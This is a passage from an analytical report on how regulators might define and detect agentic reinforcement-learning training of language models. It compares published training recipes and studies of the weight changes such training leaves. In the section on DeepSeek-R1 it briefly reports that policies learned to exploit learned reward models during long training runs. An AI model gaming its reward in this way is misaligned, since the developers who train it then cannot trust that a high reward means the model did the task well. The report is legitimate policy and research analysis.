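The argument about the two files is sound, but counting steps is a poor way to state it. In their 2023 history of RLHF, Lambert and colleagues had already modeled chatbot training as a POMDP in which each token is a step. They also point out that RLHF gives its reward only at the end and doesn't discount it, so the whole reply can count as one action, as in a contextual bandit.

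The count can also shrink for an agent. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, explain that GRPO treats a whole session with tools as a single step, in which the prompt is the state and the session, including the tools' output, is the action. Their own algorithm treats each turn as an action. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 51.3 on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with this algorithm, compared with 49.8 with GRPO. The algorithm also gave partial rewards to failed attempts, which may explain some of the gain.

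What counts as a step can thus affect the algorithm, but it doesn't change the text the model reads and writes. A session of three turns with 200 tokens each has 1 step if a step is the whole session, 3 if it is a turn, and 600 if it is a token.

The rest of the table has similar problems:

- State: A chatbot also sees only part of the situation. A user who writes "make this shorter" hasn't told it which parts matter.
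- Action: A string of text is a command only if some software carries it out. Zhang and colleagues also assume that ordinary text leaves the environment unchanged, which is wrong when the environment includes a user who reads it.
- Transition: *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) describes the environment's feedback as random. But Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, whose software trains agents on websites, games and simulated experiments, assume that each action has only one possible result.
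- Reward: Xi and colleagues also give just one reward, at the end of the session. Conversely, some methods in Zhang and colleagues' survey score individual lines of code within a single response.
- Objective: The two formulas are the same when there is only one step, as the derivation of the update rule showed.

Zhang and colleagues apply their formal distinction inconsistently when they survey the field. They group DeepSeek-R1's rule-checked training with preference-based training, then use R1 as an example of reasoning, one of the six capabilities they associate with agentic RL. They exclude work that only raises a model's scores on static benchmarks, but their section on mathematical agents includes a method that trained a model on a single problem and got nearly the same results as training on 1,200. Their section on coding agents begins with models that write a function in a single response.

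Read charitably, the survey is listing abilities an agent needs, and reasoning is one of them. That is a sensible way to organize a survey, but a developer that had trained a model only to solve equations could cite the survey in support of either answer on a declaration form.

### Information that comes back

However researchers count the steps, they agree on what text the model had in front of it when it wrote each token, and on where that text came from. Write $h_t$ for the text available to the model before its output $a_t$, and $\oplus$ for joining one text to another. If the model is only writing, then

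$$h_{t+1}=h_t\oplus a_t$$

If an environment responds to the output with $o_t$, then

$$h_{t+1}=h_t\oplus a_t\oplus o_t$$

This suggests a returned-information test, which is whether the model acts during a rollout, receives in response information it didn't write, and then continues. Grouping tokens into turns or sessions changes the number of steps, but it can't add or remove an $o_t$. The two-file example also depends on returned information, because opening a file helps only if its contents come back in time for the repair.

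Returned information doesn't include the prompt, documents the developer adds to it before the model starts, or fixed hints. For example, START, a method in Zhang and colleagues' survey, inserts prewritten hints into a model's reasoning to encourage it to run code. Unlike the code's output, these hints contain no information about the results of the model's actions.

It would be hard to prove that a particular search result changed what a model wrote next, because the model might have ignored it. In practice, the test could simply be whether the result was in the model's context when it continued. This is usually easy to see from the loss mask, because masked tokens then appear between the model's own outputs.

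The test also separates some runs labeled RLVR. For example, it separates training on equations alone from the training in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (2025), where the model plans, calls a tool, reads the response and plans again.

### One programming problem in five versions

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model's first approach is to sort the list and return the middle item, which fails when the list has an even number of items. A developer could train the model on this problem in at least five ways.

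- Text only: The model reasons about the problem and writes the function. A reward model scores the code by reading it, and nobody runs it.
- Tests run afterward: When the model has finished, software runs ten tests, and the function fails the two that use lists of even length. The reward is 0, or 0.8 if the developer gives partial credit. The model never sees which tests failed.
- An interpreter inside the reasoning: Partway through its reasoning, the model runs the function on the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The software inserts the result, which is 3. The model expected 2.5, so it corrects the function before giving its only answer.
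- Rounds of editing and testing: The model submits the function, reads a report of the two failed tests, edits the code and submits it again.
- A simulated user or tool: A second model plays a client who wants the function to return 0 for an empty list but mentions this only if asked. Alternatively, the second model plays the interpreter and predicts what the code would print.

In the last three versions, the model receives information during an attempt. The output of tests run after an attempt can change the model's weights, and so its future attempts, but not that attempt.

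The table compares the test with Zhang and colleagues' two ways of classifying such work and with Wang and Ammanabrolu's view in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The entries in the last column partly extend their reasoning to versions they don't discuss.

| Version | Does information come back? | Zhang and colleagues' formal model | Where their survey lists such work | Wang and Ammanabrolu |
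|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | No | Preference-based | Coding agents | Single-turn |
| Tests run afterward | No | Preference-based | Coding agents | Single-turn |
| Interpreter inside the reasoning | Yes | Agentic | Mathematical agents | Pseudo-multi-turn |
| Rounds of editing and testing | Yes | Agentic | Coding agents | Multi-turn |
| Simulated user or tool | Yes | Agentic | Search agents | Probably multi-turn |

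The most disputed version is the one in which the model uses an interpreter while it reasons. Ding and colleagues study this kind of training, with at most three turns, and call it both multi-turn and agentic. Xi and colleagues would probably agree, because their search tasks let the model use a Python interpreter. Wang and Ammanabrolu object that some researchers use "multi-turn" for a single question with tools attached. Someone who counted only turns of conversation, as in *ArCHer*'s example of a customer's request, would include only the version with the simulated client.

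The argument from the two files is a reason to include the interpreter, because the model runs the code to find out something it doesn't know. Wang and Ammanabrolu mainly worry that results from short questions with tools aren't comparable with results from text adventures and software repositories, where the agent must work through many turns. That is a good reason for a regulator to ask how many turns the rollouts had, as well as whether information came back, because a yes-or-no test treats one use of a calculator and a forty-turn repair alike.

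### Users and search engines played by models

A simulated client can count as an environment, even though it is only another language model producing text, because it has information that the agent can get only by acting.

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, train customer-service agents this way. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays the customer, and its weights stay fixed. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools on an airline's or a shop's database, and it earns a reward if the database ends up in the right state. The loss mask excludes the customer's words and the tools' output.

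The method also uses information that never reaches the agent. With each reply, the simulated customer privately labels its reaction, for example as confirming or challenging a proposal. The trainer uses the label to raise or lower the advantage of the agent's last action. Using the labels raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average success rate across nine sets of tasks from 34.7% to 40.6%. Only the customer's reply counts under the returned-information test. The label has the same role as the tests run afterward on the median function. Training is agentic with or without the labels, because the agent still receives the replies.

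Simulation can also replace a search engine. Zhang and colleagues describe ZeroSearch, in which a language model produces the search results so that the developer doesn't have to pay for millions of real queries. A definition that required real tools or an internet connection would exclude such training, even though the agent still searches, reads and decides what to do next.

SSRL, another method in their survey, is harder to classify. During training, the model uses no search engine, real or simulated. It writes both the queries and the results from its own knowledge, so it receives no outside information and SSRL fails the test. But the trained model can use a real search engine, so SSRL would count as agentic training if methods were classified by the developer's purpose.

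A related problem arises when a copy of the model being trained plays the user. The user's words then come from the same weights as the agent's, but the software can give the copy private instructions, such as how the client wants empty lists handled. The copy's replies can therefore contain information the agent lacks, so it makes sense to count them as returned information. If the model instead writes both sides of the conversation in one response, it gets no new information.

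### A recipe with the line built in

Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BIRD-RL*, divide their training at almost exactly this point. They train models to repair faulty SQL, the language that people use to query and change databases. The recipe has four stages:

| Stage | Method | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning imitation | SFT on 4,982 examples | Reproduces an explanation and a corrected query |
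| Tool-use imitation | SFT on 4,502 recorded sessions | Reproduces another model's actions in a database |
| Reasoning reinforcement | GRPO | Writes one explanation and one query, then stops |
| Agentic reinforcement | GRPO | Runs queries, reads the results and submits a solution |

Both reinforcement stages use the same GRPO objective, and in both the reward is the share of test cases that the final query passes. A declaration that gave only the algorithm, the source of reward and the subject matter would therefore describe them identically. The reasoning stage is like the median problem with tests run afterward, while the agentic stage is like the rounds of editing and testing.

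The agentic stage also needed different infrastructure. An agent that changes a table in one turn must see that change in the next, so the software ties each rollout to its own copy of the database until the session ends. If the agent has altered the copy, the software restores it before another rollout uses it. Records of these copies would be useful evidence for a regulator, because training on single answers doesn't need to preserve a model's changes between turns.

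The 7-billion-parameter model solved 40.6% of 500 test problems after the first three stages and 44.4% after all four. On problems that only involved querying data, the last stage added less than half a point. On database management problems it added 9.3 points, from 36.0% to 45.3%. The percentages imply that there were only 75 management problems, so the model solved seven more. Qu and colleagues don't report a run with the same amount of extra training on single answers. The result is therefore only weak evidence that acting and seeing what happens teaches something different.

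A developer using this recipe could easily answer "no" for the reasoning stage and "yes" for the agentic stage. The tool-use imitation stage is less clear. Its training data contain many database results, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 received those results when it produced the sessions.

### Recorded sessions and single-turn pieces

Developers have good reason to train on recordings, because live sessions are slow and each action has to wait for the result of the previous one. In *From Novice to Expert*, Deng, Dou and colleagues (2024) split an expert's recorded session into one prompt per action, each containing everything that happened up to that point. The model writes its own next action for each prompt, but no software carries it out. In one version of the method, a DPO loss then favors the expert's action over the model's. Deng and colleagues call the method step-wise reinforcement learning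 and use it to train agents.

*Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with GRPO. It defines two decision problems for the same task. The full problem has many turns and gives a reward only when the agent completes the task. The training problem has one turn and no transition rule. The model receives a situation from an expert's session, proposes an action and gets a reward of 1 if the expert chose the same action.

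They justify the substitution with an equation for the probability of finishing the task in the fewest possible turns:

$$P_t(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(s_t,a)\,P_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $r(s_t,a)$ is 1 if the action matches the expert's and 0 otherwise. The equation multiplies where the usual objective would add, because one wrong action makes the shortest solution impossible. If the model matches the expert 95% of the time at each of 20 turns, it completes the shortest solution with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. At 99% per turn, the probability rises to about 82%. Small improvements on single turns can therefore make a large difference to a long task.

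The formal guarantee is weaker than this suggests. Hu and colleagues prove that training lowers the probability of success by at most $4\delta$ for each remaining turn, where $\delta$ is the most the model's choices can differ between a situation in training and a similar one in use. With 20 turns left and a $\delta$ of 0.01, the probability could fall by 0.8 without violating the guarantee. Their experiments are more persuasive. A model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 70% of long planning tasks and beat models of up to 14 billion parameters that lacked this training.

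So a developer can train a capable agent without showing the model the results of its own actions. Whether a rule should cover this kind of training depends on the regulator's concern. If the concern is autonomy, as in Aguirre's proposal, an agent trained on recordings matters as much as any other. Cohen and colleagues worry instead about systems that learn to pursue reward over a long period. In Hu and colleagues' training, by contrast, the model earns its reward immediately by choosing the expert's action, so later events can't affect the reward and the model gets no credit for finding an unexpected route to the goal.

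A regulator can't distinguish these cases by the form of the data inside the trainer. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also divides each session into separate responses, each with the situation that preceded it. But the model being trained carries out the whole session itself, and every response receives the reward for the final result. An early action can therefore earn credit for what it made possible later. A regulator who saw only a batch of separate responses would have to ask who had acted in the environment and whether the reward for each response depended on what happened afterward.

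OffSeeker, the research agent trained with DPO, falls between the two because its model acted for itself, but before the DPO stage. The test is useful for OffSeeker only if the developer applies it to both the DPO stage and the sessions that supplied its data.

Information can also return between attempts. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues sometimes put a failed strategy into the prompt for a later attempt at the same task. For coding tasks, they add the output of the failed tests. Their agents already act over several turns, so their classification is clear. But a developer could do the same with a model that writes only one program per attempt. Each rollout would then fail the returned-information test, but together the attempts would closely resemble rounds of editing and testing.

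One difference would remain. A multi-turn rollout with a single final reward gives the first program credit for producing an error message that helps the second one succeed, whereas scoring each attempt separately does not. A rule could deal with this by treating attempts as one rollout whenever the output of one goes into the prompt of another, but it would then also cover some training that doesn't reward gathering information.

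### Tools that read and tools that change things

A narrower rule might count training as agentic only if the model can change its environment. Searching an archive seems less like acting in the world than editing files or deleting records. Zhang and colleagues include both, since their definition of a command covers fetching information as well as changing the environment.

Whether the environment changes and whether information comes back are separate questions, and all four combinations occur:

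| | Nothing comes back to the model | Results come back to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The environment stays the same | Writing one search query, with a reward for what it finds | Searching, reading and searching again |
| The environment changes | Writing one database update, which software then tests | Updating a database, checking the result and revising |

Zhang and colleagues describe a real case of training with a single search query. DeepRetrieval sends the model's query to a live search engine and rewards the model for the relevance of the results, but the model has already stopped generating by the time they arrive. A rule based only on whether training involved a live environment would count DeepRetrieval as agentic. Requiring that the model be able to change the environment would exclude every search agent, even one that worked through dozens of queries.

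BIRD-RL shows another problem with requiring a change to the environment. Only 9.25% of the sessions in its agentic stage altered the database, and the rest only read from it. Qu and colleagues attribute this low share to habits the model had learned from imitation. A rule that counted actual changes would therefore exclude more than 90% of the sessions in a stage its developers designed as agentic training. It could also include answers from the earlier single-turn stage, where a query that updates a table takes effect when the tests run it.

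The changes a model can make still matter if the regulator worries about accidents during training. An agent with access to a company's live records could do damage that an agent with a disposable copy could not. The developer would then have to report the permissions the tools gave the model, since the model may have used them in only a small share of sessions.

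## What multi-turn training changes in a model

The returned-information test can sort training runs, but regulating the difference would have little point if the resulting models were alike. Larger experiments than BIRD-RL's suggest that multi-turn training has its own effect, mainly on what a model does after something has gone wrong. But developers can also produce capable agents by other methods, and it is hard to tell from a finished model which method they used.

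### Better recovery without better single steps

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters before and after multi-turn training with GRPO. The models were tested on four tasks. In DeepCoder-MT, the model submits a program, reads the test results and revises it. BFCL requires sequences of tool calls, InterCode-SQL requires database queries, and FrozenLake is a game in which the model crosses a grid to reach a goal. The researchers varied the number of separate attempts at each task and the number of turns allowed in each attempt.

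The trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 128. The number of turns mattered more. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the smaller model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Task | Maximum turns | Quarter of the turns: before training | Quarter of the turns: after | All turns: before training | All turns: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
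| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL | 24 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Training made the larger model better on all four tasks when it had the full number of turns, but worse on all four when it had only a quarter of them. Some FrozenLake and BFCL problems are impossible with so few turns. But a model could in principle solve any of the programming or SQL problems in its first turn, and training didn't help on those with a quarter of the turns either.

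To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the 4-billion-parameter model in the same situations before and after training, and sampled 16 next actions from each version. For FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of every move. For DeepCoder-MT, they ran each program and counted the tests it passed. The trained version did better in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in DeepCoder-MT.

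The result changed when errors were introduced, either by making a bad move in the game or by having a smaller model damage the program. The trained version then chose the better next action in 65.7% of situations in FrozenLake and 67.3% in DeepCoder-MT. When both versions continued from the same errors, the trained one finished 51.3% of the games and the untrained one 38.6%. For the programs, the figures were 38.5% and 22.9%. In BFCL, the errors were failed tool calls from the models' own sessions. The trained version corrected 41.4% of them in its next action, and the untrained version 27.2%.

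A model can get slightly worse at single steps and still complete more tasks if it gets better at repairing its errors. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an untrained model gets each one right 80% of the time and repairs 40% of its errors. It gets past each step with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88, and past all ten with probability $0.88^{10}$, or 28%. If training lowers its accuracy on each step to 78% but raises its repair rate to 60%, it completes the task 40% of the time. But repairs take extra turns, and with no turns to spare, the untrained model succeeds 11% of the time and the trained one 8%.

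This effect is plausible because a single reward at the end of a session gives an error and its repair the same credit, as with the deleted and restored file. Training therefore does little to discourage errors that the model can fix before the session ends. In DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole sessions rose by 0.33 during training, while the average score per step fell by 0.10.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the turn limit at random during training, which sometimes left the model little room for repairs. With a quarter of the turns, the smaller model trained this way solved 38.1% of the DeepCoder-MT problems, more than before any training, and its single steps no longer got worse. The turn-level method GiGPO also improved single moves in FrozenLake. Whether single steps get worse therefore depends on how the developer sets up multi-turn training.

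The evidence for a distinct effect on recovery is stronger but has gaps. Most importantly, the experiment doesn't include a model trained on the same problems but allowed only one answer per problem, so some of the improvement might come from reinforcement learning of any kind. A program's test score also doesn't measure what can be learned from its failures, so a useful trial submission could look like a bad step. The FrozenLake result is more convincing because its exact values account for later moves.

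The likelihood analysis provides less evidence. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original model assigned the trained model's actions nearly the same probability as its own, yet whole successful sessions were far more probable under the trained model. Zhu and colleagues infer that training helps the model combine plausible actions. But a trained model's outputs are, on average, more probable under its new weights than under its old ones, and the differences add up over any long text, including a proof.

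It is also unclear whether an agent that learns to recover from errors on some tasks can do so on others. Zhu and colleagues found similar patterns in two other 8-billion-parameter models, but they trained agents on tasks much like those in the tests. *AgentRL* (2025) reports that agents trained with reinforcement learning on a single task did well on it but poorly on others, while agents trained on several tasks together did nearly as well on each as the single-task agents. A large model trained in thousands of environments might learn to recover from errors on any task, or might already have learned to do so before its multi-turn training.

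### Whether training adds new abilities

Recovery could make a model more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues about single-turn training in mathematics. Given enough attempts, the untrained model solved as many problems as the trained one, which suggests that training had only increased the frequency of solutions the model could already produce.

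Zhai and colleagues asked whether this also holds for agents. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search a small collection of paragraphs, using either GRPO or SFT on the same 200 questions. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. Where search was available, each attempt allowed up to five searches.

| Type of problem | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
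|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

A question of the last type might ask for the nationality of a film's director. Unless the model already knows the answer, it has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, and repeating the first search doesn't help. Zhai and colleagues conclude that agentic reinforcement learning extends what a model can do on such problems.

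The numbers are too small to establish this. GRPO gained five problems in the last row and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if training had made no difference. A problem that the untrained model solves 2% of the time would also look impossible in 27% of tests, because all 64 attempts would fail. The evidence that GRPO and SFT differ is stronger. GRPO solved nine problems that SFT missed, while SFT solved one that GRPO missed, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

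The result also provides little evidence that training teaches persistence. The untrained model and the GRPO model both gained little from searching more than twice. But these questions need only two searches, so persistence could not have helped much.

Zhu and colleagues' tests with up to 128 attempts are broader evidence that multi-turn training can enable a model to solve new problems. But they also cite work in which prolonged single-turn training did the same, so new abilities would not show that a model had agentic training. Whether a problem is new to a model's abilities also depends on the number of attempts allowed, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

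### Agents from single-turn training

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in a fixed sequence of separate responses. In one response the model named the files to change, and in another it wrote the change. Reinforcement learning was applied only to writing code, and it rewarded the model if the result passed the tests. The model never received the test results, so this training fails the returned-information test.

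They then fine-tuned the model on 5,016 sessions recorded from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Working as an agent, the fine-tuned model solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with one attempt at each. It had not been trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned earlier versions of the model on the same sessions. The raw base model needed about 400 million tokens of sessions to reach its best score, while the version that had completed single-turn reinforcement learning matched that score with about 8 million. That version also kept solving more issues when given more than 70 turns, while the base version stopped improving at around 50. Some of a model's persistence over many turns can therefore come from single-turn training.

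Most of the benefit came earlier in each session, with better first repairs accounting for 121 of the 140 extra successes. Over three runs, the agent built on the base model had a working fix at the end of its first repair in 484 cases, and later work added 94. The agent built on the fully trained version had a working fix at that point in 605 cases, and later work added 113. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, multi-turn training improved recovery but did not improve single steps. The models and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but the pattern is what one would expect if single-turn training mainly improves the first answer and multi-turn training mainly improves what follows it.

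Kimi-Dev's preparation included agentic material, so it is not a pure case of transfer. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on about 150 billion tokens, of which about 80 billion, counting four repetitions, were synthetic data with reasoning and agentic patterns. The version that had completed only this stage caught up with the later versions after fine-tuning on 200 sessions, so much of the head start probably came from this stage.

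Other evidence for transfer is less direct. *SWE-RL* (2025) rewarded a Llama model for writing code changes similar to those of human developers, and the model's general reasoning improved. However, its score of 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified came from a fixed workflow, so the score is not a result about agents. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) trained models on a combination of mathematics and games, and they improved on household and shopping tasks they had not trained on. But the games were also interactive, and the models still rarely completed a shopping task exactly as requested.

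Single-turn training can be enough when the problem already contains all the information the model needs. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on single answers did well in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, and that three kinds of multi-turn training made single answers worse. This is consistent with the two-file example, where the prompt lacked information the model needed.

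Reasoning training is sometimes not enough for tasks that require tools. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a version of a new base model that was trained on difficult reasoning problems but not on tool use. After this version and a Qwen model received the same introductory agent training, it did substantially worse than the Qwen model on most agent benchmarks. Adding tool-use sessions to pre-training narrowed the gap and made later reinforcement learning more stable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports that a habit of long reasoning often made models slower to adopt tools.

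In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile some of these results by distinguishing knowing how to solve a task from knowing how to operate the harness, the software through which an agent acts. They trained a small Qwen model on multi-turn BFCL tasks with two kinds of recorded session. The first kind showed how to solve the tasks but used other harnesses. The second used the right harness but spelled out every action, so the model had nothing to work out. Training on the first kind alone gave a score of 8.5%, the second alone 32.5%, and both together 58.8%.

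Reasoning training may therefore supply much of the ability to solve a task, while a few thousand sessions may be enough to teach the model to use the harness. That would explain how Kimi-Dev adapted so quickly. It explains the AliceAI result less fully, because that model was also trained as an agent before the test.

### Agents from recorded sessions

Developers can also train agents without reinforcement learning. *SWE-Lego* (2026) describes agents trained by SFT alone on 18,000 checked sessions. The 8-billion-parameter agent solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and the 32-billion-parameter agent solved 52.6%. DeepSWE, a 32-billion-parameter agent trained with reinforcement learning, scored 42.2% in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

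The sessions came from stronger agents, which another developer may have trained with reinforcement learning. A company could therefore truthfully declare that it had used only supervised training, even if its model had copied skills that agentic reinforcement learning produced elsewhere.

Skills copied through SFT may be narrower than those learned through reinforcement learning. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, the untrained model tried an average of 40 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a question, the GRPO model tried 46, and the SFT model tried only 15. Lee and colleagues found that SFT on sessions from one harness sometimes reduced performance with another almost to zero, while GRPO with one harness did not substantially reduce performance with another. Their comparison slightly favors GRPO, because their SFT also trained the model to reproduce the harness's output.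 Wang and Ammanabrolu likewise found that a few demonstrations sped up learning but that reinforcement learning remained essential for generalization. The single-task agents in *AgentRL* show that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee broad skills either.

### Looking for the method in the weights

If training methods left recognizable traces in a model's weights, a regulator could check a declaration without relying on the developer's records. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, give reasons for doubt. They split each weight matrix into $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ hold sets of directions and $\Sigma$ holds the strengths that connect them, known as singular values. Post-training changed the matrices in roughly the same way throughout the model:

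$$W_{\text{post}}\approx(UQ)\,(\alpha\Sigma)\,(VQ)^{\top}$$

The number $\alpha$ multiplies all the strengths by about the same amount, and $Q$ rotates both sets of directions together. The main experiments covered two kinds of supervised training. In an appendix, He and Cao found the same pattern in three models trained with reinforcement learning, and they called the effects of supervised training and reinforcement learning on the weights "essentially identical".

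That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Two models can both fit the formula with entirely different rotations, and He and Cao's experiments indicate that the rotation accounts for most of what a model learns in post-training. The three models were built for mathematics or translation, so they provide no evidence about agents. He and Cao also compared each model with its base version, so the measured change would include any SFT that came before reinforcement learning. *GRRR* (2026) found that when reinforcement learning followed SFT, SFT accounted for nearly all of the total change. The change from reinforcement learning was small and almost at right angles to the change from SFT.

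The one visible difference He and Cao found was that the strengths in one matrix of the attention layers grew more in reasoning models than in models trained to follow instructions. But the reasoning models had learned by SFT on another model's long solutions, so this difference points to the kind of text a model learned from. A regulator couldn't treat it as a sign of reinforcement learning.

*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found clearer differences by measuring each stage separately in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. On-policy distillation trains the model on its own outputs, as reinforcement learning does, but with a teacher's guidance on every token.

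| Change during the stage | SFT | On-policy distillation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights left unchanged | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation of the main directions in one layer | Over 10° | About 1° | Under 0.5° |
| Relative change in the singular values | About 0.001 | About 0.0001 | About 0.00001 |

The order of the stages doesn't explain the gap. The SFT stage started from the base model and the other two from the SFT model, but training a public model with GRPO directly from the same base also left 79.0% of its weights unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also found much smaller changes after reinforcement learning than after SFT with equal amounts of data and training.

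The counts depend heavily on how large a difference qualifies as a change. Shen and colleagues ignored differences of up to a thousandth of a weight's value, partly because the number format used for the models rounds many small changes away. *PRISM* (2026) ignored differences of up to 1% and found that reinforcement learning left over 93% of weights unchanged. *What Broke & Why* (2026) based its threshold on how widely the weights vary and found that reinforcement learning changed none. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of weights changed under both SFT and reinforcement learning. A regulator would have to fix the threshold before comparing two models.

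Even with a fixed threshold, counts of changed weights wouldn't match the labels on a declaration form. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites a finding that PPO, GRPO and DPO all change only 5% to 30% of weights, so preference optimization can look like reinforcement learning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of changed weights grows as reinforcement learning continues, which could make a long run harder to tell from SFT. Studying a model's internal activity may not help either. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports a consistent trace of SFT in that activity, but no trace of GRPO detectable above the normal variation between runs.

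These comparisons are between SFT, distillation and reinforcement learning. A rule about agentic training would need to distinguish single-turn from multi-turn reinforcement learning, and both apply the same kind of update to the words the model wrote. Measuring the change also requires the model from before that training stage, which a regulator with only the finished model wouldn't have.

Testing behavior has similar problems. A regulator could look for the pattern Zhu and colleagues reported, in which training helps only when the model has many turns. But that also requires the earlier model, and varying the turn limit during training largely removes the pattern. The harness can also affect results more than the training does. Lee and colleagues' untrained 4-billion-parameter model completed between 4% and 36% of a set of medical-record tasks, depending only on the harness.

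If the developer handed over checkpoints from before and after each stage, a regulator could probably tell whether a stage declared as SFT made the large, widespread changes typical of SFT. The regulator would still need the rollouts to find out whether a reinforcement learning stage had one turn or forty.

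## Published recipes that fit several labels

A regulator can learn little about training from a model's weights, so the developer's own account is the natural place to start. Several companies that release open models also publish technical reports on how they trained them. These reports are often frank and detailed, but the companies use different names for the same training. Some combine several kinds of reinforcement learning in one stage, and others apply reinforcement learning to separate models and then train the released model to match them.

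### Mixed rewards in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek made the first, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to a base model without SFT beforehand. The reward came entirely from rules, which gave credit for a correct final answer or code that passed test cases, and for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. R1-Zero's training was both RLVR and reasoning RL, and few people would label it differently.

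DeepSeek trained R1 itself in more stages than R1-Zero. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning much as it had for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It then used rejection sampling to collect new examples, fine-tuned again, and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning. There it used rules to score mathematics, code and logic problems, and reward models to score the helpfulness and safety of answers to general requests.

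About three-quarters of the last stage was reasoning RL, although DeepSeek introduces it as a way to align the model with human preferences. General requests and preference rewards appeared only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because DeepSeek found that longer training on those rewards could lead the model to exploit them.

The preferences used to train the helpfulness reward model also came from a language model, though the description suggests they were human. DeepSeek had the earlier DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of answers four times and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear average verdict. The procedure was that of RLHF, but because the judge was a model, RLAIF is more exact. A developer could therefore justify calling this one stage RLHF, RLAIF, RLVR or reasoning RL. Agentic RL doesn't fit, because the model wrote a single response to each question and received no new input while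 writing it.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models, also from 2025, are harder to classify. The largest ones went through four stages: SFT on long examples of reasoning, a stage called Reasoning RL, more SFT, and a stage called General RL. Reasoning RL used GRPO on only 3,995 problems with automatic checkers, and in 170 steps it raised the biggest model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 70.1 to 85.1.

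General RL covered more than 20 tasks. In some, the model had to follow formatting instructions, and in others it had to give answers that people would like. In the tasks meant to improve its ability as an agent, the model called tools over complete multi-turn interactions and received real execution results. The rewards came from rules, from a language model that compared answers with a reference, and from a reward model trained on human preferences. The stage therefore included RLVR, RLHF and agentic RL, but its name mentions none of them, and a regulator who searched the stage names for "agent" would find nothing.

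Alibaba trained the six smaller Qwen3 models differently, first to reproduce the outputs of larger models and then through on-policy distillation, with a larger Qwen3 model as the teacher. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage recipe. It would be fair to say that Alibaba did not train the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with agentic RL, although the model's teacher had learned to use tools that way.

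### One stage for everything in DeepSeek-V3.2

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) describes a more thorough mixture. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in fields including mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. The specialists then produced training examples for a single model, which nearly matched them. Finally, DeepSeek trained that model for thousands of steps in one GRPO stage that combined reasoning, agent tasks and what the company calls human alignment.

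DeepSeek combined the types of training in a single stage to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on one kind of task after another tends to lose skills it learned earlier. It reports that the mixed stage avoids this problem and balances performance across fields. A declaration rule that required a label for each stage would conflict with this sensible engineering decision, because the developer no longer has a separate stage for each label.

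For the agent tasks, DeepSeek published counts:

| Agent tasks | Number | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real | Generated by models |
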